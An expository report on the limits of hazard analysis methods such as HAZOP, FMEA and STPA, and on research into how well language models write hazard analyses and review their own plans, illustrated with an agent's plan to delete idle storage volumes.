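At the end of the phase, the contractors had listed 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common. That gives an estimated total of about 47, of which each contractor had found 85 to 88 per cent. Halfway through, the corresponding figures were between 48 and 67 per cent, depending on the contractor and on whether the count included some optional features. Different designs explained only some of the difference between the lists. Excessive vibration and inadequate ventilation, for example, were each listed by only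 one contractor.

Each contractor had by then spent about 350 hours on the preliminary hazard list and two related tasks. They still disagreed about the severity of 12 of the 35 hazards they shared. In two cases, one contractor rated a hazard negligible and the other catastrophic, though design differences could explain some of this (one used more toxic materials, for example).

Teams miss more in shorter exercises. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) describes two workshops, held on the same day, about a London service that monitors patients on the blood-thinning drug warfarin. Two matched groups of five staff, all new to hazard analysis, worked from the same diagram of the service. One group spent two hours answering "what if" questions about each step and found 61 risks. The other spent six hours on a healthcare version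 of FMEA and found 72. Fewer than half the risks on either list matched a risk on the other, even partly. The "what if" group fully identified none of the 12 risks that the FMEA group considered most serious, and partly identified five.

A slightly adjusted version of the formula that biologists use, with each partial match counted as half a match, gave an estimated total of 190 risks. By that estimate, each workshop found between 32 and 38 per cent of them.

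These results help estimate *h*, the chance that an analyst with true premises finds a given hazard. The earlier example set *h* at 0.9, about what specialists achieved after hundreds of hours. If *h* is 0.6 and the other values stay the same, the chance that the plan ends up safer falls from 0.77 to 0.65.

### Where the blind spots come from

If teams simply forgot things at random, more time and more people would fix most of the problem. But some kinds of hazard go missing again and again. Kaszniak (2009), in *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses*, reviewed cases that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board had investigated and concluded that companies kept misapplying the methods, which left hazards "either undetected or unappreciated". Miller and Lakhani (2025), in *PHAs*, list ten common misses for readers of the magazine *Chemical Engineering Progress*. (A PHA is a process hazard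 analysis, the chemical industry's name for HAZOP and related studies.)

Several of the ten misses are hazards that a team identifies but doesn't fully analyze. For example, a team may write "potential overpressurization" in the consequence column without saying how high the pressure could get. A vessel at 1.3 times its maximum working pressure may only bulge, while one at 3.5 times will almost certainly burst, so nobody can judge whether the safeguards are good enough without that figure. Other misses have more to do with what the methods make a team look at.

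**Start-up, shutdown and other unusual work.** A HAZOP team usually takes the design intention from a drawing of the plant in normal operation. During a start-up the intention changes, so "no flow" may be correct at one step and dangerous at the next. The team can catch this by treating each step of the start-up procedure as a node, but that means more meetings. The team also needs a procedure to study, and the operators at Equilon had none for a partly filled drum.

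Teams tend to record familiar failures when time is short. *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis* describes a radiotherapy training seminar where groups with little time for discussion mostly recorded common failures from routine practice. Teams that aren't given the records of a plant's modifications may also carefully analyze equipment that no longer exists in that form.

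**Interactions in which nothing breaks.** Each row of an FMEA starts with a failed component or step. There is no obvious row for a dangerous combination of parts that each work correctly, such as the Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors and engine software. HAZOP handles these cases somewhat better because a deviation doesn't require a broken part, but the team works through one node at a time, and the trouble may only appear several nodes away. Pasman and Rogers argue in *HAZOP* that a process has so many possible interactions, each able to set off a chain of others, that imagining them soon overwhelms the human brain.

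**A single cause can defeat several safeguards.** Suppose a tank has two alarms, and each fails on one occasion in 100. If the failures are independent, both alarms fail together about once in 10,000 occasions. But if a tenth of each alarm's failures come from a shared cause, such as a power cut, both fail about once in 1,000. An FMEA team that considers one failure at a time never examines joint failures. A HAZOP team may consider them and then dismiss them. Miller and Lakhani report that teams often dismiss severe scenarios as "double jeopardy", meaning that they would require two independent failures at once. Teams should first check that the failures are independent. In the storage plan, the loss of the volume and the loss of its snapshots are not independent.

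Miller and Lakhani recommend assuming the bad outcome has happened, even if nobody can name the cause, and asking what would detect it or limit the damage. A team that can't explain why a compressor would shake itself apart can still fit a vibration sensor.

Pasman and Rogers note that users of HAZOP recognised early on that it dealt poorly with human error and organisational failure. A piping diagram shows valves and instruments, but not that the night shift is short of staff or that everyone skips a tedious check. In the warfarin study, the FMEA group asked whether patients understood their treatment, but "parked" the question because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise, and it never reached the final list. Neither of the study's two groups said much about communication with family doctors, which investigations of earlier incidents had identified as a key problem. Potts and colleagues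 trace this to the diagram that both groups used, which covered only what the clinic controlled.

Miller and Lakhani warn that a hierarchical team can discourage people from raising concerns. For example, an operator may know that his crew ignores an alarm but prefer not to mention it in a meeting with the plant manager.

**Fatigue and box-ticking.** Hazard analysis is slow. Westgard quotes an estimate that a typical hospital FMEA takes 96 hours of staff time, with eight people attending eight 90-minute meetings. Pasman and Rogers say that a team that has brainstormed all morning gets much less done in the afternoon. Tired people can still fill in a worksheet, and their later rows will look much like the earlier ones. Scores can make this worse, because a team may focus on lowering its RPNs and lose sight of the patients. An agent doesn't tire, but that doesn't show that it has thought about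 each row.

### STPA against FMEA and fault trees

Leveson developed STPA partly to deal with interactions in which nothing breaks, so one might expect it to find more than the standard methods. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) tested this in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* with 21 engineering and computing students at the University of Stuttgart. The students analysed the software of a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and listed its safety requirements. Each of three groups of seven used all three methods, each on a different system, after two hours' training per method.

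| Method | Share of listed requirements | Share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

STPA took about a quarter longer than FMEA and produced about a third more requirements. The differences in effectiveness were statistically significant, but they are based on three lists per method, all written by beginners.

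The scoring also limits what the result means. The first measure, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call recall, is the number of requirements from one method divided by the number from all three. The three averages add up to 100 per cent, so either no two methods ever produced the same requirement, which seems unlikely, or the count included duplicates. If it included duplicates, a method can score higher by producing a longer list, whether or not its entries are new or important. This objection applies less to the share of requirement types, where STPA's lead over FMEA is small.

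In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack and Read compared STPA with three other methods that treat people and equipment as one system. They checked each analysis against a benchmark, so they could count false alarms as well as hits. STPA had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest false alarm rate. However, only one analyst used each method, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from the skill of the analyst.

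STPA showed little or no advantage in other comparisons. One researcher applied FMEA to a car's collision-avoidance system and found 21 hazards, while another applied STPA and found 22, with 13 in common. The types of hazard were broadly similar, although only the STPA analysis included hazards that arose from interactions between components. In another test, of STPA and two other systems methods, people again identified the most risks with STPA, but the methods did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how consistently people applied them on two occasions.

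In the car study, either researcher working alone would have missed at least eight hazards that the other found. Adding a second method or analyst therefore looks more useful than searching for the best single method. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* supports adding analysts. Individuals in that study did poorly against an expert analysis, but the results improved significantly when the researchers pooled the individual lists.

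### Why nobody can prove that a list is complete

To prove that a list of hazards is complete, an analyst would need to compare it with another list already known to be complete. Accident records can't provide that list, because a hazard may exist for the whole life of a plant without the conditions that would turn it into a loss. Caseley and colleagues point out that even after a system is decommissioned, its accidents may not have revealed every hazard.

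Comparing two lists helps, but it can underestimate the total because the biologists' formula assumes that the two searches are independent and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Suppose a system has 40 easy hazards and 20 obscure ones, and two teams each find all the easy ones and none of the others. The formula gives 40 × 40 ÷ 40 = 40, so both teams appear to have found everything when they have missed a third of the hazards. Agreement between teams with the same training and documents is therefore weak evidence that their lists are complete. In the warfarin study, neither group mentioned the risk of injury or infection from needles, although the clinic takes blood samples, so that hazard contributed nothing to the estimate of 190.

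A team can at least show that it followed its search pattern to the end. It can record that it applied all seven guidewords to every node, or that it considered all four kinds of unsafe control action for every command. This partly meets Taylor's condition, because a reader can see what the team did and didn't investigate. But the record doesn't cover hazards outside the pattern or show that anyone thought hard about each combination.

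Proving that a hazard list is incomplete is much easier than proving that it is complete. One real hazard missing from the list is enough, and so is a large difference between the results of two methods that are both presented as comprehensive.

### What defenders of the methods reply

Few defenders of the methods claim that they find everything. Pasman and Rogers accept that nobody can guarantee a complete HAZOP, but they see systematic work by knowledgeable people as the only way to tackle systems this complex. They treat the analysis as part of a larger effort in which a company also monitors the plant and learns from near misses, so it can add scenarios the team overlooked. Miller and Lakhani attribute the ten misses to how teams use the methods and offer a remedy for each.

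This reply is partly convincing. Many of the failures described above came from short meetings, missing documents or the wrong people in the room, and the defence contractors show how much a list can improve during a project. The reply explains the omitted doses less well, since both hospital teams drew on several professions and had described the process correctly. It also makes the methods hard to criticise, because anyone can blame a missed hazard on the people who missed it.

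Another defence is that imperfect analysis is better than none. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) describes the introduction of FMEA in a Finnish children's hospital department that had never used such a method. Small teams analysed eight processes in two to four hours each, identified 59 failure modes and planned 52 corrective actions. The researchers judged the method suitable, but staff had proposed 19 topics, and the teams left 11 unanalysed, seven of them for lack of time.

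It is harder to establish whether such exercises prevent harm. Färlin‐Helin and colleagues note that studies of FMEA usually recommend corrective actions but seldom report fewer failures afterwards. Potts and colleagues explain that even if safety did improve, it would be difficult to separate the effect of the analysis from the effects of other changes.

They also suggest that the discussion may improve safety as much as the list does, because staff come away more aware of the risks in their work. A pharmacist who has spent six hours thinking about how a warfarin dose could go wrong may notice a problem that nobody wrote down. When an agent analyses its own plan, the finance team learns about the risk to its accounts only if the agent tells them.

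## How well language models write hazard analyses

An agent needs some skill at hazard analysis before it can analyse its own plan. Researchers have measured that skill separately since 2023 by giving models systems that somebody else designed. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) had a human analyst question a chat model and use its replies to think of possible causes of hazards. Later studies had models write whole worksheets, which is closer to what an agent would have to do alone.

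### Similar worksheets, invalid scenarios

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same piping and instrumentation diagram and prompt. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, and versions of Llama and Gemini. Each wrote worksheets dozens of pages long, which the researchers compared with one that experts had prepared.

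All four models scored above 86 per cent for similarity to the experts' worksheet. Yet only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios they wrote were valid. (A scenario is the chain from a cause, through a deviation, to a consequence.)

These results are compatible because similarity and validity depend on different parts of a row. The similarity figure is an F1 score, which combines precision (how much of the model's output matches the reference) with recall (how much of the reference the model's output matches):

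F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For text, a simple version counts matching words. Suppose the experts' row and the model's row read as follows:

- Experts: "level controller fails and closes the outlet valve, so the tank overflows"
- Model: "level controller fails and opens the outlet valve, so the tank overflows"

Eleven of the 12 words match, so precision, recall and F1 are all about 92 per cent. But the model's row is wrong, because an open outlet drains the tank.

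Much of a HAZOP worksheet is predictable. A model can reproduce a good part of the experts' vocabulary by copying equipment names from the diagram and combining them with the standard guidewords. But whether a row is valid depends on the few words that give a direction, a place or an order of events.

Gemini wrote the most scenarios, averaging 34.3 per worksheet. If its share of valid scenarios fell within the reported range, roughly 7 to 13 per worksheet would be usable, and a reader would have to reject more than 20 others.

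The share of valid scenarios shows how much checking a model's list needs before anyone can act on it. It doesn't measure the share of hazards the model missed, because thirteen valid scenarios might cover everything important in the plant or leave out the worst accident. The figure therefore doesn't give a value for *h*, the chance that an analyst with true premises finds a given hazard.

### Safeguards that would fit any system

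Most of the safeguards in the worksheets were procedural, meaning that they relied on people doing something, such as following an instruction or inspecting a valve, rather than being engineered into the plant. Lee and colleagues treat this imbalance as a sign that the models had a limited range of ideas for reducing risk.

This is likely because procedural advice requires less knowledge of the plant. "Check the level regularly" is sensible for almost any tank. An analyst proposing a device that shuts the inlet at a high level has to know which valve to close, how fast the tank fills, and whether the device would depend on the sensor that has failed. A piping diagram shows only some of this information.

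The storage plan has the same two kinds of safeguard. "Review the list carefully before deleting" is procedural and relies on the agent noticing its own mistake. Keeping the snapshots for six months works even if the agent misses the mistake.

Models do not always favour procedures, however. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams asked ChatGPT 3.5 in November 2023 to analyse six consumer products, including fire extinguishers, hammers and window blinds. They classified 63 of its 114 proposed remedies as eliminating the hazard through design, 17 as guarding against it, and 34 as warning or training people.

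The design advice was often as general as the procedural advice. One suggestion was to give an electrical system "built-in safety features", which any competent designer would do already. One expert complained that the advice about hammers would make as much sense for steak or aeroplanes. Other remedies were specific but absurd, such as building eye protection into a hammer or keeping fire extinguishers wherever people use whiteboard markers.

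Vagueness therefore seems to be the more basic weakness. It is easy to miss in a worksheet, because a cell looks complete even when the safeguard in it is vague.

### STPA in one request or in steps

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, tested whether it matters how people and the model divide the work. They used the ChatGPT of 2023 on two systems that human experts had already analysed with STPA: a car's automatic emergency brake and a scheme that adjusts customers' electricity use to protect the grid. They tried three arrangements:

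- In a single request, the experts named the system and the method, and ChatGPT did the rest. It found some unsafe control actions that the published lists lacked, but missed some that they contained.
- The experts prompted ChatGPT through STPA one step at a time without checking its answers. It found everything on the published lists and more.
- The experts also studied each answer and used their own knowledge to frame the next question. This produced the most complete results and took the most time and skill.

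The second result is less encouraging for an agent working alone than it looks, because the published lists were a low standard for comparison. The list for the brake command had four entries, and one of them said only that braking for too long or too short a time causes a hazard. In the third arrangement, the experts deserve part of the credit. Qi and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT was not reliable enough to use without human intervention.

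Their test also stopped after the list of unsafe control actions, because the published analysis of the brake stopped there. The test therefore left out STPA's last step, where an analyst of the storage plan would discover that the agent takes "unattached" to mean "unneeded".

*Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) was more critical. The researchers had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) without help. FRAM maps how a system's functions depend on one another, so that an analyst can see how ordinary variation in several of them might combine to cause an accident. ChatGPT gave fuller answers than Gemini and followed the requested format more closely. Neither model treated the system as a whole or followed up on its earlier output.

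The second failure undermines STPA in particular because each step builds on the one before. A model that fails to connect the steps can still list many unsafe control actions, and would do well in a comparison that counts them, as Qi and colleagues' did. A reader who tried to trace one of those actions back to a loss would find the missing connection.

Better prompts might help a model keep its analysis coherent. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, studied this by analysing a portable system for producing drinking water. They divided the HAZOP into several prompts, supplied worked examples and told the model to reason in small steps. Experts on the system then reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Fulford and colleagues present the technique as support for early hazard identification, with experts still judging the result.

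### Ratings of severity and likelihood

Once a model has listed the hazards, it has to rate them. Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, tested general-purpose models on a complete FMEA, starting from diagrams of car systems. Against answers validated by an experienced safety engineer, the models were 92 per cent accurate at identifying signals and classifying components, and 70 to 90 per cent accurate at scoring severity, occurrence and detectability. Poorly drawn diagrams made the output much worse, and the models could not reliably devise new ways to detect a failure.

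The risk priority number (RPN) multiplies three ratings, so even if each rating is 70 to 90 per cent accurate, all three can be right much less often. If the errors were independent, all three would be right for 34 per cent (0.7³) to 73 per cent (0.9³) of the failure modes. Some of the errors might be too small to matter.

Product safety professionals were harsher about ChatGPT 3.5. In Collier and colleagues' survey, 13 of them gave 24 assessments of its output. About 79 per cent of the assessments rated its list of failure modes good or better for completeness. For the numbers the pattern reversed:

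| Rating in the FMEA | Experts who called it poor or fair |
|---|---|
| Severity | 54% |
| Likelihood | 70% |
| Detection | 65% |

Several experts thought the ratings were too high. One wrote that they "seem too severe and too common", and another that nearly every hazard was rated as likely and hard to detect. Other ratings were too low. ChatGPT gave poor drainage in a dehumidifier a severity of 5, which apparently reflected the damage to the machine but not the flooded house.

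In a cybersecurity study, newer models rated risks lower than professionals did. Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, wrote 18 questions about a fictional supplier's security, with mostly reassuring answers. Fifty professionals and five models from 2025 (ChatGPT 5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Scout) rated the risk in each answer from 0 to 10. The professionals' average was 3.60 and the models' was 1.94, and the models' average was lower on every question.

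The models and the professionals still rank the risks in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.81. A model's ratings might therefore help a team decide what to examine first. They would be much less useful for a rule such as "ask a person about any risk above 3", because the professionals' average rating is above 3 and the models' is not.

Pinto and colleagues say the models underestimated the risks, but the supplier was fictional, so its true risk is unknown. The professionals disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 2.44 points, and only 21 of the 50 worked in information security. Senior staff and specialists gave higher ratings than the rest, so the models were even further from the most experienced people. ChatGPT 5, the most cautious of the five models, averaged 2.92 and did not differ significantly from the less senior group.

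The two surveys found errors in opposite directions, so an operator can't correct a model's ratings by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The difference may come from the models' inputs. ChatGPT 3.5 was asked how products fail and injure people, whereas the later models were given a supplier's favourable account of itself.

### Tests of models from 2026

Most of these studies used models that were old by late 2026. The most recent large test, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compared nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 3,000 cases from real car projects. All the cases concern a car that delivers unrequested drive force, in varying traffic, weather and road layouts. Certified safety engineers wrote the original analyses. Two reviewers agreed on about 90 per cent of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

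Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for car electronics, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether the driver or others could avoid the harm). A fixed table turns the three ratings into a safety class. The lowest class, QM, requires only ordinary quality management, and classes A to D are increasingly strict.

A second model scored how closely the written parts agreed with the engineers' text. Wu and colleagues scored the ratings by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the classes so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. Every score runs from 0 to 1.

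| Part of the analysis | Type of score | Best result among the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | Agreement with engineers' text | 1.000 |
| Safety goal | Agreement with engineers' text | 0.557 |
| Chain of events | Agreement with engineers' text | 0.200 |
| Severity | Macro-F1 | 0.514 |
| Exposure | Macro-F1 | 0.318 |
| Controllability | Macro-F1 | 0.216 |
| Safety class | Macro-F1 | 0.261 |

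Wu and colleagues conclude that the models often write plausible hazards but classify risk poorly. The scores suggest that the written hazards are weaker than this implies. The models almost always identified who could get hurt, but they scored low on the chain of events because their accounts of how the harm would happen rarely matched the engineers'. Some of those accounts may have been valid alternatives, but the low score is hard to dismiss because the scoring model's marks correlated closely with certified engineers' marks on a sample of 180 outputs. Wu and colleagues attribute many of the failures to details of the situation that the models left out.

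Telling the models to write out their reasoning before answering usually made the ratings worse. The share of class A, B and C cases that the models wrongly put in QM, the category for cases that need no special safety measures, rose from 14.9 to 41.0 per cent. For class C, the most serious in the collection, it rose from 10.8 to 39.2 per cent.

Overall accuracy sometimes improved at the same time, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would think the written reasoning had helped. One version of Qwen3.5 improved from 23.7 per cent of cases classified correctly to 53.3 per cent. A large share of the cases in the data are QM, so a model that chooses QM more often can get more cases right overall while missing more of the dangerous ones.

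When an agent fills in a worksheet, it is reasoning in writing. The worksheet may help a reader see the model's errors, but the car data give no reason to assume that filling it in will improve the model's ratings.

Language models, at least older ones, are also weak at identifying hazards that arise from a combination of conditions. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, Iqbal (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small Llama 3.1 8B, sensor readings from 60 scenarios. They scored between 0.975 and 1.000 at recognising a single reading above its limit. When several readings were high at once but each was below its limit, the models consistently gave no precautionary warning.

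The models in Iqbal's test were given all the readings but seem to have treated each one separately. Putting the readings in a table gave no consistent advantage over plain prose, and GPT-4o did significantly better with prose.

None of these experiments included the models that led the field at the end of 2026. Those models may well do better, particularly at following cause and effect through a diagram. But the nine models in the car study were much newer than those in the HAZOP study, and they also produced convincing text with faulty content.

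### Forcing the model to consider every command

Software can prevent one kind of omission altogether. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, describe an STPA tool called Constitutional Meta-STPA, in which a conventional program controls the structure of the analysis and a language model supplies the content. It works as follows:

1. The model proposes the losses, the hazards and a control structure, which lists each controller and its commands.
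2. The program creates one slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action.
3. The model fills each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why that type does not apply.
4. For each unsafe control action, the program creates a further slot, and the model fills it with a constraint that would prevent the action.
5. The program checks the finished analysis and blocks the PDF and email versions if it finds errors, unless an engineer records a reason for overriding it.

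If the control structure for the storage plan contains only the agent, with the commands "list", "select" and "delete", the program creates 3 × 4 = 12 slots, including one for deleting a volume too early, which the model cannot skip. With a slot like this, the two hospital teams might also have remembered to consider omitted doses.

The slots cover only the controllers and commands that the model named in the first step. If the model leaves out the finance team, the program won't add it. If the model includes the team, with the command "object to a deletion", four more slots appear. One is for the case where the team doesn't object, and the obvious explanation to enter there is that nobody told the team about the plan.

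The models differed greatly in how many unsafe control actions they listed. When Tetteh and colleagues ran the tool on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller, Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, listed an average of 183 per system and GPT-4o listed 45. The program was the same, so the difference must come from how many controllers and commands the models named and how many slots they marked as not applicable.

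Work can also be missing even when every slot is filled. When DeepSeek-V3's replies broke off in eight slots, the program recorded those slots as "not applicable". An auditor could find them in the program's log, but anyone who only counted filled slots would think the analysis was complete.

The automatic checks have a similar limit. They look for vague wording, unsupported references to standards, and constraints without a responsible controller. They might reject "monitor the tank adequately", but they could not detect that the outlet valve in the earlier example should close instead of open.

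Adding structure only to the prompt has mixed effects. In their STPA prompt, Qi and colleagues named the controller, the command and the component it acts on, and asked for all the types of unsafe control action. They compared it with a general prompt ("You are a safety expert...") and with no special prompt, using 38 commands from the electricity scheme. The STPA prompt raised the share of correct entries by about 9 percentage points over no special prompt, but it produced on average 1.5 fewer correct entries per command than the general prompt. The model wrote less and a larger share of it was correct, which suits a reader with little time but may leave hazards out.

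### When the tool analyses itself

Tetteh and colleagues point out that a tool for writing safety analyses can itself cause harm, so they ran STPA on such a tool. The controllers were the language model, the checks, a step that compares the output of different models, the gate that blocks exports, and the engineer. The hazards included an unlogged model call, a report sent out with unresolved errors, and a doctored system description that steers the analysis.

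The result was a "constitution" of 29 principles. Twenty-one concern the analysis, such as not inventing safety standards, and eight concern the surrounding system, such as keeping an audit log and recording the model version used. Tetteh and colleagues then gave the tool a description of itself to see which principles would reappear in its analysis.

A strong pair of models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, recovered 18 of the 21 principles about the analysis and all eight about the machinery. A weaker pair from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, recovered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. Tetteh and colleagues attribute the missed principles to the models' limited ability rather than to the wording of the principles.

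The full constitution was in the prompt during these runs, so the models had already seen the answers, and the results aren't evidence that strong models can find unknown hazards. A program scored the analysis by searching for set patterns of words, so a model could gain a point by repeating a phrase from its instructions or lose one by expressing a good idea differently.

Other runs of the weaker pair raise doubts about the conclusion too. Its score on the eight principles about the machinery changed when the models stayed the same:

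| Models | Constitution in the prompt | Length of the tool's description | Principles recovered (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pair | All 29 principles | 227 words | 8 |
| Weaker pair | All 29 principles | 227 words | 3 |
| Weaker pair | None | 227 words | 6 |
| Weaker pair | All 29 principles | 66 words | 4 |
| Weaker pair | All 29 principles | 490 words | 8 |

The weaker pair matched the strong one when given a longer description of the same components. The longer description gave the pair more phrases to reuse and led it to write more, which gave the scoring program more chances to find a match. Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that the score partly measures the amount of text. They also report that the score had earlier risen to its maximum only with the strongest constitution, but that this result did not recur when they repeated the test.

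Some evidence points the other way. The word patterns for the eight principles almost never matched in analyses of an emergency brake, so they don't automatically match any long safety document. The strong pair also recovered all eight principles when it analysed a different AI tool, for code review, whose description never mentioned audit logs or version records. However, the constitution was in the prompt for this run too, so the pair could have taken the principles from there.

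The run without a constitution is the fairest test of discovery, because nobody had told the models what to find. The weaker pair recovered six of the eight principles in that run, and an average of 4.7 over three repeats. This suggests that even older models can derive sensible safety rules from a description of a system, although this description named several of the safeguards they were supposed to discover.

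A better test would hide the answers from the model. Researchers could choose an accident that happened after the model's training ended, give the model a description of the system as it stood before the accident, and have engineers judge whether the analysis included the hazard that led to it. For the storage plan, they could leave a record of the quarterly attachments among the account's logs and see whether the model used it. Such a test would cover only hazards the examiners know about, but success would be evidence that the model can find hazards nobody pointed out to it.

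### Cheap drafts and expensive checking

Mylius expects models to take over part of a systematic analysis, which would leave human experts with less to do. He cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and knowing about them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Many organisations that would like such a result can't spare engineers to do the analysis.

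Language models have made drafts of hazard analyses much faster and cheaper to produce. Liang and Sin's *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* describes a sequence of prompts that produces about 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes. The cheapest model in Lee and colleagues' study wrote a worksheet for about one US cent.

Models also apply a good deal of technical knowledge to hazard analysis. Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, had Claude Opus 4.1 write accident scenarios for a nuclear plant and then analyse the human errors that might occur in them. They found the scenarios technically coherent, with appropriate procedures and system responses.

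Detailed instructions can also make a model more likely to follow good practice. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad practice, such as inventing references or skipping a type of unsafe control action. Instructions containing 21 principles for the analysis raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The effect was large, although no practising safety engineers scored the answers.

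Checking which rows are valid still takes a long time. If 200 rows had the same share of valid scenarios as those in Lee and colleagues' study, between 38 and 74 would be valid. At two minutes a row, a competent reader would need nearly seven hours to check all 200, compared with the 20 minutes it took to write them. A human HAZOP team can spend more working hours than that on a single simple node, so the draft could still save time. But the reader must also look for hazards that no row mentions, and a draft can influence what people look for.

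Mylius's argument is therefore strongest where experts can check the output. Liang and Sin take the same view, and expect engineers to spend less time drafting and more time reviewing. They note that few industrial HAZOP studies are available to test a model against, which makes it hard to know when less review would be safe.

Using several models would improve coverage, much as pooling analysts' lists does for human teams. Collier and colleagues gave the same prompts to ChatGPT 4, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity, and each model produced some useful failure modes that the others missed, along with some invalid ones. The researchers found combining the lists by hand a heavy burden.

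An agent working alone has no expert to do this sorting, so it has to decide which of its rows describe a real danger, using the same knowledge of cause and effect that produced the invalid ones.

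## Whether a model can find the faults in its own plan

Before it acts, an agent can reread its plan and worksheet for mistakes. This self-review involves judging whether the plan is sound, saying what is wrong with it, and revising it. A model can do one of these well and another badly. With the storage plan, an agent might judge step 3 risky without working out that the finance team needs one of the volumes. Or it might name that hazard and then raise the limit from 30 idle days to 60, which would still destroy accounts that the team opens once a quarter.

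Researchers have mostly studied self-review on puzzles, because a program can tell them for certain whether an answer is right.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) gave GPT-4 100 problems from Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks with a mechanical hand. One rule is that the hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. GPT-4 wrote a plan, and a separate prompt told it to check the plan and explain any errors. The researchers included that explanation in a request for a new plan, and repeated the cycle until GPT-4 approved a plan or reached 15 rounds. For comparison, they replaced GPT-4's check with VAL, a program that tests every action in a plan against the rules.

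GPT-4 solved 40 problems at the first attempt, 55 when it reviewed its own plans and 88 when VAL reviewed them. Some of the gain with self-review may have come from having more attempts. GPT-4 approved 92 of the final plans, but 38 of those were invalid.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) added three puzzles. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that linked points have different colours. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with the names of the actions and objects disguised. Self-review lowered GPT-4's success on all three. In the table, the miss rate is the share of wrong answers that GPT-4 approved, and the false alarm rate is the share of right answers that it rejected.

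| Puzzle | Success alone | With self-review | With an exact checker | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

In graph colouring, the damage came from false alarms. GPT-4 rejected almost every correct answer and replaced it with a worse one. An agent reviewing its own worksheet could similarly delete a correct row or a good safeguard.

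The design of the loop probably explains much of the difference between the 18.6 per cent miss rate in Blocksworld and the earlier result, in which GPT-4 approved 38 of 45 invalid final plans. The loop stops at the first approval, so a single mistaken approval makes an invalid plan final. A reviewer that misses 18.6 per cent of invalid plans has about a 95 per cent chance of approving at least one in a run of 15 (1 − 0.814¹⁵), assuming that its errors are independent. An agent that keeps revising its plan until it can find no more hazards runs the same risk.

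GPT-4 also explained errors poorly. It cited links that were not in the network and misjudged whether an action's preconditions were met. In Game of 24, it sometimes calculated correctly that an expression equalled 24 but still marked it wrong.

Accurate, detailed feedback did not always help GPT-4 revise its answers. It solved 38 per cent of graph-colouring problems when an exact checker only marked answers as wrong, and 34 per cent when the checker listed every error. It solved 44 per cent when it was asked the same question up to 25 times without feedback and the checker picked out a correct answer. In Blocksworld, however, naming the first error raised success from 60 to 87 per cent. Overall, GPT-4 gained most from a reliable checker that ended the attempts once an answer was correct.

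### Checking each action in turn

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got much better results with no outside checker. They gave the reviewing model the rules of the puzzle and told it to do three things for every action in the plan:

1. Find the action's preconditions in the rules.
2. Check whether they hold at that point.
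3. Apply the action and write down the resulting state.

On 600 Blocksworld problems, this raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate from 49.8 to 85.5 per cent. The rate rose to 89.3 per cent when the model reviewed each plan five times and took a vote, and an exact checker would have raised it to 91.5 per cent. A single self-review therefore achieved about 86 per cent of the gain possible with an exact checker, compared with 31 per cent for GPT-4 in the 2023 test.

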